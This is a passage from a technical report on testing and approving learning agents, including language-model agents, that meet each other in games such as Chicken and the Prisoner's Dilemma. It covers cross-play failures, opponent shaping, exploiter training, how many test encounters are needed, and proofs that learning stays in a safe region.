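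How well LOLA agents do with new partners depends on the game. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained pairs of LOLA agents separately and then swapped their partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the new pairs cooperated. In an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, different runs had settled on different concerts, and agents used to different concerts failed to coordinate, although each had done well with its original partner.

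To expose this problem, testers need a game with several good outcomes that the players rank differently. Examples are Chicken and two drivers meeting on a narrow street, where each driver prefers that the other yield. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't work because it has only one obvious way to cooperate.

### Partners with another standard of fairness

Developers may also disagree openly about what a good outcome is. Suppose a couple get 4 and 1 if both go to hear Bach, 2 and 2 if both hear Stravinsky, and nothing if they go separately. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the largest product, another common measure of fairness. Each choice is defensible. But if one company trains its agents to maximise the total and another to maximise the lowest payoff, each product works perfectly with its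 own copies, while a pair made up of one from each company goes to different concerts and gets nothing.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They studied it with a modified form of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich. The agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment strategy that minimises the other player's payoff. It switches to punishment when the other player appears to defect. Some agents used the players' total payoff as their welfare function, and others used the total minus a penalty for inequality.

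The agents were tested in four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated with partners from other runs too. The uneven Bach or Stravinsky game and a bargaining version of the Coin Game leave room for disagreement about how to cooperate. In these two games, performance fell slightly when independently trained agents shared a standard, and sharply when they did not.

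The bargaining Coin Game has two special coins on its grid. The players can collect the "cooperation" coin only together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the largest total reward, but under the standard that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less may take a disagreement coin now and then. A partner that cares only about the total can mistake this for defection and punish it.

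Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome under at least one of the two standards:

| First player's standard | Second player: total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

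When the first player maximised the total and the second wanted less inequality, the cooperation score fell to 0.12. When the standards were swapped, it was 0.92. The players probably clash only when the one who benefits less insists on compensation and the other refuses it. If the better-off player favours equality, this conflict doesn't arise. Testers who tried only one assignment of standards could have missed the failure.

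The agents that accept either standard are "norm-adaptive". Such an agent starts with one standard, or welfare function, from its list. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent draws again from its list at random. It checks for this disagreement before it checks for defection, so it doesn't punish a partner for following another reasonable standard of fairness. Norm-adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. An approver could therefore require every product to include one specific standard in its list, whatever else its developer prefers.

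But others can exploit an agent's flexibility. An agent that accepts either standard ends up following the preference of a partner that accepts only one. Refusing to be exploited can also leave an agent worse off, as the concert example shows. Suppose "both always hear Bach" and "both always hear Stravinsky" are each an equilibrium, and each player insists on its favourite. The player who prefers Bach then gets at most 2, its payoff when both hear Stravinsky. If it could get more, a player in the Stravinsky equilibrium would gain by switching to the Bach strategy, so that outcome would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the other player gets at most 1, its payoff when both hear Bach. In practice, both may get nothing.

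Stastny and colleagues also prove that two agents of this kind can end up punishing each other permanently. In their construction, each agent maximises its welfare function when playing copies of itself and punishes forever after a single deviation. Each treats actions that are fair under the other's welfare function as deviations, so from some point on neither gets more than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to.

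These experiments give the agents more information than rival products would have. The agents know each other's rewards, and the adaptive ones choose from a short list that the researchers wrote. Stastny and colleagues also picked their training settings by how well the agents did in self-play, which is a natural way to tune an algorithm but doesn't prepare the agent for partners with other standards.

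### Different learning algorithms

In their tournament, Lee and colleagues paired each algorithm with every other entrant. In the small payoff games, each pair of training runs played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, and the score was the average payoff per round, including the early matches. The seven entrants in the Chicken tournament were DUOS, M-FOS, SHAPER, LOLA, POLA (a later variant of LOLA), a naive learner and Reciprocator, which shapes its opponent through rewards tied to the opponent's returns. LOLA and POLA had to estimate their opponent's strategy from its moves.

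DUOS had learned its update rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma and played Chicken without retraining. The crash rates below follow from the combined payoffs, as before:

| Pair | Payoff of first | Payoff of second | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.92 | 2.92 | 0–2.7% |
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.51 | 1.74 | 0–13% |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.44 | 2.54 | 0.4–17% |
| DUOS and Reciprocator | 2.48 | 1.83 | 14–28% |
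| DUOS and POLA | 0.51 | 0.73 | 75–79% |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.30 | 92–93% |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 0.07 | 0.27 | 93–94% |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 0.06 | 0.26 | 94–95% |

DUOS and M-FOS together scored 0.41 points per round. A round without a crash gives them at least 5 points combined, so they must have crashed in at least 91.8 percent of rounds. Despite its excellent result in self-play, DUOS scored 0.11 against M-FOS, below the maximin value of 1 that it could have secured by always swerving.

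Slow learning can't explain these crashes. If DUOS began by yielding half the time and moved towards yielding as fast as its rule allows, it would crash about 19 times with a driver who always goes straight, but it crashed more than 900 times in 1,000 rounds. M-FOS and SHAPER drive straight, and DUOS does not yield to them.

One likely reason is that DUOS learned the rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who always goes straight is to yield. DUOS receives its own payoff table as an input, but it had trained with only one table, so it had no chance to learn how to play with a different one.

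Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken itself, and it behaves very differently. This comparison comes from a tournament without SHAPER:

| Measure | Trained on Prisoner's Dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff against a copy | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Payoff against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Crash rate with M-FOS | At least 92% | At least 3% |
| Average tournament score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
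| Rank among six entrants | 1 | 3 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so no test with copies would have distinguished the version that yields to M-FOS from the one that crashes into it. The remaining 3 percent or so is about 30 crashes per lifetime, not far above the 19 that a driver starting at random would need to learn to yield, even if it learned at top speed. The safer version still crashes too often for a real road, but most of its crashes could happen while it is learning to yield.

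The ranks are misleading. The version trained on Chicken earned more, yet it dropped from first place to third because yielding also raised its opponents' scores, with M-FOS's average rising from 1.60 to 2.31. Ranks also depend on who takes part. When SHAPER joined the tournament, the original DUOS fell from first to third in Chicken although the algorithm had not changed. It still had the highest average score over all five games in the study. An approver needs the crash rate for each pairing and should judge the algorithm by the highest one.

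Khan and colleagues found a similar gap in a richer game. Their agents move around a grid, collect tokens for cooperation or defection, and then play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma based on what they have collected. The agents had trained only with naive learners, and Khan and colleagues then paired them with one another. The table gives the payoff of the agent in each row:

| | With SHAPER | With M-FOS | With the Good Shepherd |
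|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.5 | 7.3 | 28.6 |
| M-FOS | 5.1 | 16.3 | 1.4 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.2 | 1.9 | 0 |

SHAPER and M-FOS each earned about 16 with copies of themselves but only 7.3 and 5.1 with each other. Two naive learners trained together earned about 5.6 each, so pairing SHAPER with M-FOS removed most of the benefit of shaping. The Good Shepherd, by contrast, earned nothing with its copy and 20.2 with SHAPER. A tester therefore can't predict how an agent will do with other learners from how it does with its copies, or the reverse.

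### Choosing opponents for the test

A weak or faulty opponent makes a test too easy. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce published results for each algorithm before admitting it to their tournament, and they set the pass mark in advance in almost every case. They excluded Advantage Alignment after none of six runs reproduced the behaviour reported in the Prisoner's Dilemma. No code was available for that experiment, so they had rebuilt the method from the paper. The fault could lie in their reconstruction, but an approver should ask for a working demonstration before relying on the method. The training schedule that teaches M-FOS to cooperate with its copies also failed its check in the Coin Game. Only one of three runs reached the target, even with the original code.

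Opponents must also be able to learn during the test. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues noticed that a trained agent could collect the coins before a beginner reached any. The beginner then got too few rewards to learn from, so its poor results were weak evidence about shaping. The researchers changed what the players see so that a beginner could learn even against a skilled opponent.

Real opponents change their habits too. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, the opponent stops learning without warning after two matches. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SHAPER adapted to the change and averaged −0.8 per round. A version without memory of earlier matches averaged −1.25, because it kept using moves meant to shape an opponent that could no longer learn.

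A delivery van may meet a naive learner, a copy of itself and a stubborn driver within an hour. The DUOS tournament does not cover such changes of partner, because the agent faces only one opponent in each lifetime and starts afresh for the next. Testers should therefore also change the opponent partway through a lifetime. In particular, they should have the agent meet a long series of drivers who yield, and then a copy that has had the same experience.

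### Opponents trained to exploit the algorithm

Established algorithms were designed for other purposes, so testing against them may not reveal a weakness that an opponent trained to exploit the agent would find. Testers can search for such weaknesses by freezing the agent's update rule and training an opponent against it. The agent's strategy still changes during each encounter, but the rule that changes it stays the same throughout the opponent's training.

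Lee and colleagues made this part of DUOS's training, in six rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. They train a new exploiter, a small neural network, to earn as much as it can against the current rule over a lifetime. Before each match, the exploiter sees DUOS's current strategy and then chooses its own.
2. They play all earlier versions of the rule against all the exploiters so far, and calculate the mixture of exploiters that leaves the best of those versions with the lowest payoff.
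3. They train the rule for another 200 steps. Copies now make up 30 percent of the training weight, exploiters from the mixture 30 percent, naive learners 25 percent, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat 15 percent.

An evolution strategy trains the exploiter by making many small random changes to its network, measuring which ones raise its payoff, and moving the network in the direction of those changes. This doesn't require a formula for how DUOS learns, so testers could use it on a product whose inner workings they can't inspect.

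For the final measurement, Lee and colleagues trained fresh exploiters that DUOS had not met in training. They define exploitability as

$$U(B^*,A)-U(B_0,A),$$

where $A$ is the rule under test, $B^*$ the trained exploiter, and $B_0$ a reference strategy. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, exploiter training cut this number from 0.376 to 0.144, and it fell in all ten runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it went from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference small enough to be chance. DUOS's average score in Chicken hardly changed.

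Exploitability can mislead an approver in Chicken because it measures how much others could gain from the agent, not how much damage they could do. The version of DUOS that keeps crashing into M-FOS has an exploitability of 0.020, while the version that yields has 0.885. The dangerous version scores far better because an opponent gains nothing by driving into it.

A safety test needs exploiters with a different goal. They should search for the opponent that minimises the owner's payoff,

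$$\min_B U(A,B),$$

or, better still, the one that causes the most crashes. In a zero-sum game this is the same as looking for the most profitable opponent, which may be why exploiter training helped most in Matching Pennies. In Chicken, the most harmful opponent simply drives straight, and the test shows how many crashes happen before the agent gives up and yields. More complicated opponents might do worse damage by yielding long enough to make the agent bold and then going straight.

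An exploiter's failure to find a weakness is only weak evidence that none exists. DUOS's exploiters have about 1,600 parameters and limited training, so a larger network might find something they missed. But they see DUOS's exact strategy before every match, which a real attacker usually could not. Testers should report how much effort the search took and leave out of the final test any exploiters the developer used in training, since the algorithm has already learned to handle those.

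### How many encounters are enough

Suppose that an algorithm crashes with probability $p$ in each encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no crash in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below $p$, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

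A test with $n$ encounters and no crash shows that the crash rate is below about $3/n$. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, which is how often two drivers crash at the randomised equilibrium of severe Chicken, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a crash. To establish that the vans meet their limit of one collision in 36.5 million meetings, testers need about 110 million meetings without a collision.

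The specification applies separately to copies, other makes and human drivers, so each group needs its own 110 million meetings. At a million meetings a day, the full fleet would take about 110 days to produce that many, and the product would have been released long before then. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation, and its reliability is limited by how accurately the simulation models drivers.

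A plan that tolerates one crash needs more encounters, about $4.7/p$, which for the vans is around 173 million. Testers have to choose the plan before they start. If they extend the test after every crash, or let the developer resubmit until a version passes, the stated confidence level no longer holds. An algorithm exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

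The number of rounds played can overstate the number of independent encounters. Each pair of training runs in the DUOS tournament played 128 lifetimes of 1,000 rounds, or 128,000 rounds in total. If all the rounds were independent, a record with no crashes would rule out crash rates above about 1 in 43,000. But the rounds within a lifetime depend on the same two strategies and on what happened earlier. If the question is how often two agents fall into a pattern of constant crashing, each lifetime counts as one observation. Observing 128 lifetimes without that pattern would rule out only rates above 2.3 percent.

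Differences between training runs limit the evidence even more. DUOS has five runs, and by the exact formula, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. A company that sells one frozen rule can avoid this problem by testing that rule at length. If it retrains the rule every month, each new version could fail, and the old test results don't apply to it.

### Proving that learning stays in a safe region

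Since direct testing becomes so expensive at low crash rates, an approver may prefer a proof where one is possible. The trapping regions of Czechowski and Oliehoek, described earlier, are sets of strategies that joint learning cannot leave. The check is simplest for a box, in which each adjustable number $x_i$ has a lower and an upper limit. If $F_i$ is the direction in which learning moves $x_i$, the conditions are

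$$F_i>0\ \text{ wherever } x_i \text{ is at its lower limit},\qquad F_i<0\ \text{ wherever } x_i \text{ is at its upper limit}.$$

In one of their examples, two companies repeatedly adjust how much they produce, and each follows the gradient of its own profit. With the example's costs and prices, the directions are

$$F_1=0.5-2x_1-0.2x_2,\qquad F_2=0.5-2x_2-0.1x_1.$$

If the two companies' outputs start in the box where $x_1$ is between 0.15 and 0.3 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, small enough steps keep them there, so neither output can fall to zero. When $x_1$ is 0.15, $F_1$ is at least 0.14, so the first company raises its output. When $x_1$ is 0.3, $F_1$ is at most −0.12, so it cuts its output. The second company does the same, because $F_2$ is at least 0.27 when $x_2$ is 0.1 and at most −0.115 when $x_2$ is 0.3.

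Most learning rules are too complicated to check by hand, but a computer can check them if testers know a limit $L$ on how quickly the learning direction can change between points. The computer calculates the direction at the centre of one side of the box. If the direction points inwards by more than $L$ times half the side's diameter, it must point inwards everywhere on that side. If the margin is too small, the computer cuts the side in half and checks both pieces. It stops when every piece has passed or when it finds a centre where the direction points outwards.

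The proof holds only for steps below a certain size, which can be very small. Czechowski and Oliehoek also studied two learners that circle an equilibrium without reaching it. When the learners affected each other only weakly, the proof covered steps of up to 0.0046. With four times the influence, it covered steps of up to $10^{-17}$, at which an agent would learn practically nothing. The approver therefore has to compare the product's step size with the largest one the proof covers.

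When the learning rule is available only through a simulator, testers can check sample points on the boundary. In the example with four traffic-light controllers, each 60-second cycle must give both directions at least 20 seconds of green, so each controller's setting must stay between 20 and 40 seconds. The four ranges form a box with eight sides, and Czechowski and Oliehoek checked 125 points on each side. All 1,000 points passed. The checks took about half an hour on 32 processors, while following a single learning path for 500 steps took about eight hours. The checks would amount to a proof if they also knew that the learning direction changes slowly enough between neighbouring points, but the simulator does not provide this.

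The number of points grows exponentially with the number of quantities that the agents learn. With $N$ quantities and $m$ points along each dimension, testers need

$$2N\,m^{N-1}$$

points. At five points per dimension, this gives:

| System | Quantities | Points to check |
|---|---|---|
| Four traffic lights | 4 | 1,000 |
| Two agents with five probabilities each | 10 | 39 million |
| Two copies of DUOS, including their memory | 138 | About $10^{98}$ |

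DUOS falls in the last row because its next step depends on 64 numbers stored in memory as well as on the current strategy. It also learns from randomly sampled matches, so its steps vary even when everything else is the same. Checking the average direction of these steps would not rule out an unlucky series that takes the agents out of the region.

Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest using symmetries between identical agents, which would suit a test of copies. They also point out that a large network can be frozen except for its last layer, which keeps learning. A van's developer could go further and, after training, freeze everything except two settings, such as how long the van waits before it moves and how far it reverses to let another vehicle pass. Two copies would then have four changing settings between them, the same number as the traffic lights.

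## Language-model agents as learners that meet each other

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, based on the text before it. A language-model agent uses one to act for someone, for example to negotiate a price or run a program. Most owners can't change the network, but the agent's behaviour can still change a great deal during use. An approver therefore has to find out which part of the agent is learning before applying the results about learning agents to it.

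### Three ways a deployed agent can learn

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, write a language-model agent's strategy as

$$\rho_\theta(w\mid c),$$

the probability that it produces the text $w$ after reading the text $c$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $c$, the prompt, contains the agent's instructions and any record of events that it has received. Learning can change $c$ or $\theta$.

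The fastest learning happens within a conversation. The record in $c$ grows with every exchange, and the same network responds differently as a result, which researchers call in-context learning. This resembles DUOS, in which a frozen update rule reads a record of play and alters the strategy, except that here a single network serves as both the update rule and the strategy.

An agent with stored memory carries part of $c$, such as notes or a summary, into later conversations. If it has noted that a supplier gave way after two refusals, it may open the next negotiation with a refusal, even though $\theta$ has not changed.

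Further training changes $\theta$. Garcia Segura and colleagues mention models that keep learning from data gathered in their encounters with other agents. If a provider trains a shared model on such data, what the model learns from one owner's encounter with an opponent reaches every copy, including those that never met that opponent.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Which agents it affects |
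|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The prompt | Until the conversation ends | One |
| Stored memory | Text carried into later prompts | Until someone deletes it | Those that share the memory |
| Further training | The parameters | Until the next training run | All that run the new version |

A test that starts every encounter with an empty memory covers only in-context learning. If the product keeps a memory between encounters, testers need to let it fill up, ideally by having the agent face a long series of opponents who give in.

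### Why near-copies meet so often

Many companies build their agents on the same few models. If model $i$ runs a share $s_i$ of all agents and they meet at random, two agents run on the same model with probability

$$\sum_i s_i^2.$$

If three models power 50, 30 and 20 percent of agents, and agents meet at random, 38 percent of encounters are between two agents running on the same model. Their owners may be competitors who have never heard of each other.

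Such agents are near-copies that share the same $\theta$ but have different instructions and memories. These differences can matter a lot. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour when the language changed from English to Vietnamese. The two versions of GPT-3.5 that failed to clear the road for an emergency vehicle differed only in some extra training on driving conventions.

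A newer version of a model can cooperate much more or much less than an older one. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. These rates combine games against copies, other models and scripts. The stated total of 51,906 trials is also inconsistent with the two parts of the study, which should give about 57,900. Even so, the shifts are large enough that an approval for one version is poor evidence about the next.

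### Copies that adapt only through the prompt

In most experiments on language models playing games, the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so the agents can adapt only to what is in their context. In one-shot games, that context includes no earlier rounds.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against one another, copies of themselves and simple scripts. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points when both cooperated and 5 when both defected. GPT-4 and its copy cooperated in all ten rounds, while Claude 2 and its copy both defected in nine.

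Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in every round, but self-play did not reveal a serious weakness. Against a script that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Two copies never trigger this reaction because neither defects first, but a single mistaken move would probably have locked them into mutual defection. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt included a statement that the other player can make mistakes.

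In a version of Bach or Stravinsky with football and ballet, two copies of GPT-4 chose the same event in only 60 percent of rounds. When both copies first had to predict the other's move, they chose the same event every time, but it was always the one player 1 preferred. All the rates for single pairings are multiples of 10 percent, so each seems to come from one ten-round game. The results show that these outcomes can happen but are weak evidence of how often they do.

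Larger samples come from Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each. Over ten rounds, each player repeatedly chooses whether to add nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a shared pool. The target is a total of 120, and if the group falls short, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$. An equal split means paying 2 per round. Below $p=0.5$ the group does best by paying nothing, and above it by reaching the target exactly. Groups of six copies played 110 games per model, with $p$ ranging from 0 to 1:

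| Model | Games that reached the target | Average payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |

The Qwen3 copies typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but almost all of them contributed nothing in the last. All of these groups would have reached the target if each copy had repeated its previous move. The Grok copies made the opposite mistake and kept contributing after their group had reached the target. An approver who looked only at the success rate would rate Grok and Gemini equally, although the Grok copies kept a quarter as much as the Gemini copies.

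Gemini's success depended on its partners. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six Gemini copies with Qwen3, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. An exact equal split leaves no margin, so the group misses the target if a single payment is missing.

The models reacted to their partners, but crudely. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, they played the best response in only 186, and in all of those the best response was the equal split, though Claude Haiku and Gemini mostly stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but in the games they contributed about the same amount at every risk. An agent's correct answers about a game are therefore weak evidence of how it will play.

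### Promises make Chicken more dangerous

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on crashes between copies. It contains 1,535 one-shot scenarios, which a language model wrote based on a catalogue of AI risks, including military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario has the structure of a simple game, and 379 are versions of Chicken. Fifteen models played both sides.

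Both copies cooperated in 47 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 77 percent of the Chicken scenarios. In Chicken, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best combined outcome 92 percent of the time, while Qwen3 8B reached it only 36 percent of the time. Pairing different models lowered the score across all games by an average of 6 points.

Cobben and colleagues also tried five ways of helping six of the models to coordinate. In Chicken, two of these methods made collisions more common. Both copies drove straight in 6 percent of scenarios without help, 26 percent when the prompt described an exchange of messages beforehand, and 38 percent when it described a binding contract. The models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve.

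If both drivers have been told that the other will yield, they crash. This resembles the crash between two shaping agents, but here the prediction that the other would yield came from the prompt and neither agent was learning, so the experiment confirms only part of the mechanism.

A trusted mediator who gave each side a private recommendation worked best, raising the share of best outcomes across all games by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, a mediator can tell one driver to go and the other to wait, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

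Copies might also coordinate by reasoning that they are copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), thirteen models were told only that the other players ran the same model, and they could not communicate. Two of them consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium in two-player games, but performance dropped substantially in team games with four or more agents. In Chicken, a driver who is certain that its copy will make the same choice should yield, because otherwise both crash. But when two vans meet on a narrow street, the same reasoning leaves both of them waiting.

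Bargaining can fail less visibly when both agents ask for too little. Affonso found that Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent on average in games where two players each name the share they want and get it if the demands total no more than 100 percent. Two copies that both made such demands would leave at least 18 percent of the money unclaimed.

### One language model trained to shape another

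Garcia Segura and colleagues studied agents that learn from each other by further training. Both players began as gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and answered each round with a single token, such as "S" for swerve or "G" for go straight. A standard reinforcement-learning method adjusted a small set of added parameters.

Their algorithm, ShapeLLM, adapts the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Training works as follows:

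1. The shaper and a naive learner play 20 rounds. The naive learner sees the game's rules and the previous round's moves.
2. The naive learner updates its parameters to earn more in the next 20 rounds.
3. The shaper doesn't update yet, but its prompt keeps a running count of how often each outcome has occurred.
4. After five such episodes, the shaper updates its parameters to increase its total payoff over all 100 rounds.

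The shaper therefore benefits from early moves that teach the naive learner to give in later. It uses memory as well as training, because the counts in its prompt show how the naive learner's habits are changing.

In their version of Chicken, both drivers get 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, over five or ten random seeds:

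| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The pairs of naive learners behaved much as the payoff slopes in the first section predict. They defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hunted hare in 90 percent of the Stag Hunt runs. In Chicken, they settled into a pattern where one driver yielded to the other. The shaper led its partner to the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it pushed its opponent's payoff almost as low as it could go.

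In Chicken, the shaper sharply cut its own swerving early in training, and the naive learner gave way. The opponent's starting habits made little difference. The shaper averaged at least 2.95 whether the opponent initially swerved about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. Starting habits mattered much more when two naive learners played each other. In a control experiment, a naive learner given extra information usually beat another naive learner, but it lost every time when the researchers changed the other player's initial habits by renaming its actions.

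Crashes were rare after training. The drivers' payoffs add up to 4 in every round without a crash and to −10 in a crash, so a combined average of $T$ means a crash rate of

$$k=\frac{4-T}{14}.$$

With rounding, the shaper and its opponent crashed in at most about one round in 700.

None of the main experiments pairs two shapers. That pairing is worrying because M-FOS and SHAPER agents trained only against naive learners crashed in about 94 percent of rounds when they met in the DUOS tournament. A ShapeLLM agent also trains only with an opponent that eventually gives way. If two shapers met in this version of Chicken and neither gave way, each would receive −5 instead of the expected 3, an arrogance penalty of 8 points.

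### How exploitable agents can learn to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how two agents' attempts to exploit each other can lead them to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents are small sequence models that predict the next item in a record of play, much as a language model predicts text, but they did not learn from human language.

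The mechanism depends on extortion, which M-FOS also learned against naive learners. Suppose, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the first section, that an extortioner cooperates 80 percent of the time after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. An opponent who always cooperates gets −1.4 per round, while one who always defects gets about −2. The opponent therefore does better by cooperating, even though the extortioner then gets more, at −0.8 per round.

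If two such extortioners meet and both cooperate in the first round, cooperation soon breaks down. But each can gain by becoming more generous. The table gives their total payoffs over 100 rounds, depending on how often each cooperates after the other has cooperated:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | −195 | −195 |
| 100% | 80% | −192 | −189 |
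| 100% | 100% | −100 | −100 |

Moving from 80 to 100 percent pays for either agent, whatever the other does. Once both have moved, they are playing tit-for-tat.

Weis and colleagues reproduced this process in stages. They first trained an agent against random strategies, each defined by five probabilities. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during an encounter and respond well. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. An agent that adapts within an encounter can be exploited because others can reward and punish it. Finally, they let two extortioners train against each other, and both became more cooperative, within each encounter and from one encounter to the next.

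The stages aren't necessary in practice. In the main experiment, agents played half of their 100-round encounters against random strategies and half against another learning agent, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Playing random opponents kept them adaptable, and playing other learners let them extort and be extorted. They ended up cooperating under two training methods. One was an ordinary method that treats the other agent as part of the environment. The other used the sequence model to simulate possible continuations and favour actions that led to higher predicted rewards.

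Cooperation depended on both parts of the design. Agents that trained only with other learners ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that were given information identifying their opponent. Weis and colleagues ran the experiment with ten random seeds. The result is awkward for an approver who wants agents to recognise their copies, because recognition in this experiment removed the pressure that had led to cooperation.

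These tests covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where extortion means making cooperation worthwhile. In Chicken, an extortioner gets its way by threatening a crash. Suppose two drivers play 100 rounds of the severe version, and the first expects the second to go straight. If the first driver always yields, it scores −100. If it accepts one crash and the second driver yields for the remaining 99 rounds, the first scores −1. If the second driver keeps going straight after the crash and the first yields for those rounds, the first scores −199. Accepting the crash gives a higher average score if it has more than an even chance of making the second driver yield. Agents trained against adaptable opponents could therefore learn to begin encounters with a collision, even if they later avoid crashing.

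### How much carries over from small games

The studies differ in what can change during the experiment and in which agents meet:

| Study | What can change | Agents | Mutual loss between agents of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Prompt | Language models | Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect in 0% of rounds (GPT-4) to 90% (Claude 2) |
| Huynh and colleagues | Prompt | Language models | Group misses the target in 0–98% of games |
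| Cobben and colleagues | Nothing | Language models | Chicken: 6% crashes, or 38% with contracts |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Prompt and parameters | One small language model | Naive pairs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but avoid crashes in Chicken; no shaper pairs |
| Weis and colleagues | Record of play and parameters | Small sequence models | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation with mixed training, defection without it |

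The exact results for LOLA don't transfer to language models, because LOLA's update requires second derivatives and the opponent's parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore had to use trial and error. In-context learning also has no fixed step size, so a threshold such as a look-ahead rate of 0.005 has no direct equivalent.

The payoff table is also a less reliable guide to how a language-model agent will behave, because its behaviour can depend on how someone describes the game, even if the incentives stay the same. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to their stories, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 points, and the share of best combined outcomes fell by 10.6. With only the numbers and no story, the models defected in 91 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma games. An approver can still use the arrogance penalty to find dangerous situations,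 but has to test the agent on the descriptions it will receive.

Most of the theory also concerns two players. With six players, one partner's missed payment can ruin a group of otherwise reliable copies, and testing two copies would not show how much margin a larger group needs.

The incentive behind the collision does carry over to language models. A language model can learn to drive straight until a naive opponent yields, and two models that each act as if the other will swerve can crash. No experiment here shows two language models learning to collide this way, but a test would be easy to run. Testers could have two trained ShapeLLM agents play Chicken with their parameters frozen, then again while both continue to train. The agents should keep their running counts in both versions, because a shaper whose counts record a hundred opponents giving way may be slower to detect one that won't.

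## Whether an owner gains by fielding the safe algorithm

An approver can reject a dangerous algorithm only where owners need approval. Elsewhere owners choose for themselves, and they also control any settings that an approval leaves open. Their choice is a game in which each owner picks an algorithm, the agents meet and learn, and each owner receives what its agent earns. A safe algorithm will spread without enforcement only if owners do well by choosing it, given what the other owners choose.

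### Two answers from the Tandem game

Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about this owners' game for the Tandem game, in which two riders facing opposite ways push on their pedals.

Hutter let the owners choose between LOLA and SOS, a variant designed to be less arrogant. He set all step sizes and look-ahead rates to 0.1 and averaged 100 runs from random starting points. The owners did better when both chose SOS than when both chose LOLA. But LOLA exploited SOS and was the better choice whichever algorithm the other owner picked. The owners therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Hutter expects them to choose LOLA unless they coordinate.

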